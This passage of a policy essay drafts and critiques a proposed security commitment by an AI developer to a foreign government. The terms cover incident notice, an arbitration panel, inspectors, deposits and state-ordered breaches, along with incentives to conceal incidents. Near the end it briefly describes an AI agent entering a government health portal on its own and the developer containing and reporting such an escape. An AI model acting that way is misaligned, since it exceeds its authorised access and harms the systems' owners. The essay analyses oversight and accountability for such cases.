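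3. The developer will warn the counterparty within 72 hours of discovering an incident and deliver a full account within 30 days.
4. The developer will give 180 days' notice before it ends or restricts a service to the counterparty.
5. The promise holds while the counterparty trains no frontier model and does not use the developer's services to attack others. The developer may suspend it only after a panel finds a serious breach.
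6. Each side appoints one member of the panel, and the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague appoints the chair. The panel decides by majority within 45 days.
7. Inspectors whom both sides accept may read the logs, interview employees in private, and confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. They may visit twice a year and after any incident.
8. The developer deposits $250 million with a bank in a third country and loses all of it for a deliberate breach. For an unintended incident it pays $20 million plus the damage if it gave notice on time, and $100 million plus the damage if it did not.
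9. The developer may withdraw after 12 months' notice, but remains liable for earlier acts. A buyer or successor takes over the promise. The counterparty may resume its own AI development on the day it receives notice.
10. If a government orders the developer to break the promise, the developer will contest the order and tell the counterparty where the law allows. Each month it will certify that it is under no such order. If it obeys one or fails to certify, the counterparty receives the deposit and is free of its own obligations, and partners chosen in advance take over the service.

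Several of these terms have precedents. The idea of continuity partners comes from Microsoft's arrangements for Europe. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of agreement. They also describe secure chips that could confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested, but they add that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state and that tests of AI systems are still at an early stage. Inspectors would therefore learn more about the developer's conduct than about what its model might do.

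The panel has to be independent of both the developer and its home government. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities ground unsafe aircraft. An American agency of that kind might judge well whether a model is safe to release, but a foreign government would hardly accept its ruling on whether an American company had helped American intelligence.

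The size of the deposit depends on how likely the panel is to prove a breach. If the developer could gain $80 million by secretly helping to attack the counterparty, and the panel would prove it 40 per cent of the time, the deposit has to exceed $200 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. At $250 million, the expected loss is $100 million. A developer with tens of billions in annual revenue could easily afford that, but one large government contract might be worth far more than $80 million. The two sides would have to revise the figure as the company grew.

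### A hostile reading

The word "knowingly" leaves a loophole, because the developer could sell its model to a defence contractor and tell its staff not to ask what the contractor does with it. The drafters could close this loophole by making the developer responsible for any use that a reasonable review of its own logs would have revealed.

That repair fails when the customer runs the model on a classified network that the developer cannot see. Military and intelligence agencies are likely to insist on such networks. Patell and Guest note that the US government has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military AI, with a ceiling of $200 million. A developer with such customers could not honestly give the first clause as written. It would have to exclude classified work openly, which would leave the counterparty exposed to the user it probably fears most. An open exclusion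 is still better than vague wording, because the counterparty can then offer less in return.

The 72-hour deadline has a similar weakness. The 72 hours start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. They should start when the developer's logs or monitoring tools first record clear signs of an intrusion, whether or not an employee has read them.

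The payments for incidents also give the developer a reason to conceal the most damaging ones. Suppose that the counterparty has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a concealed incident by itself. If an incident causes $10 million of damage, reporting it costs the developer $30 million (20 plus 10), while concealing it has an expected cost of $33 million (30 per cent of 110), so the developer reports it. If the damage is $50 million, reporting costs $70 million and concealment has an expected cost of only $45 million. Concealment becomes cheaper than reporting when the damage exceeds about $14 million.

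| Damage | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing, first draft | Expected cost of concealing, with fourfold damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $30 million | $33 million | $42 million |
| $50 million | $70 million | $45 million | $90 million |
| $200 million | $220 million | $90 million | $270 million |

If a developer that concealed an incident had to pay four times the damage on top of the $100 million, reporting the incident would cost it less than concealing it, whatever the size of the damage, provided the chance of discovery was at least 25 per cent. The payments therefore depend on effective inspections. The developer must also be liable for more than its deposit, which would not cover the largest claims.

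The second clause covers systems that the developer or an affiliate runs, but not copies that a thief or a member of the public runs. No company could reasonably promise to protect everyone from every use of a stolen model, but it could promise to report the theft immediately. The present draft would not require such a report, because the theft itself does not affect the counterparty's systems.

A developer with allies in its home government might abuse the clause on government orders by asking for an order to get out of its promise. The draft removes this incentive by paying out the deposit whoever was to blame. But the home government could also forbid the bank to pay, and a bank that does business in dollars would probably comply sooner than Qatar did over Iran's money. So the deposit would have to be in another currency, at a bank with little to lose in the developer's home country. The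 monthly certificate is also vulnerable to government interference. A government could order the company to keep quiet, and American courts have not clearly settled whether it could force the company to keep issuing a certificate that had become false.

The counterparty could also cheat. It might lure a developer's agent onto a poorly protected government site and then claim $20 million. The logs would help the panel recognise this, and the agreement could deny payment for any site the counterparty had deliberately left open. A government could also train a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, which would be as hard to find as under an agreement between states.

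### Whether only states can give such assurances

Some would say that a company should not offer anything like a security assurance. States decide whether to use force, and a state can override any company on its territory. A developer's promise not to take part in an attack would not stop its government from using another supplier, taking over the company or attacking by other means. The promise could do harm if a foreign government trusted it and gave up capabilities it needed against the company's home state. On this view, a country that fears American AI should negotiate with the US government.

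This is right about attacks that a government orders. No clause in the model commitment would stop a determined state, and the tenth clause offers at most a warning, some money and a release from the bargain. A government that mainly fears invasion or sabotage by the developer's home state should give up very little in return.

It is less convincing about harm that no government orders. Under general international law, a state is not usually responsible for a private company's acts unless it directs or controls them. An American promise not to attack Australia would therefore not ordinarily have covered an OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal on its own. OpenAI can contain its agents, keep the logs and report an escape. A state could require all this by law, but it would still depend on the company to comply, and a victim abroad would need the state to enforce the law.

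A company's promise can also be easier to enforce than a state's, because states have broad immunity from having their property seized. Most countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce arbitration awards made abroad, and those courts can seize a company's property. Microsoft's announcement, for example, described its data centres in Europe as permanent structures that "aren't on wheels".

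The two kinds of promise would work best together. The developer's home government could sign a short undertaking not to order a breach, or to give the counterparty the same 12 months' notice before ordering one. If the government signed, ordering the company to break its promise would also break the government's own. A government that wanted to remain free to order a breach would refuse to sign, and the counterparty could judge from the refusal how much to rely on the company's promise.
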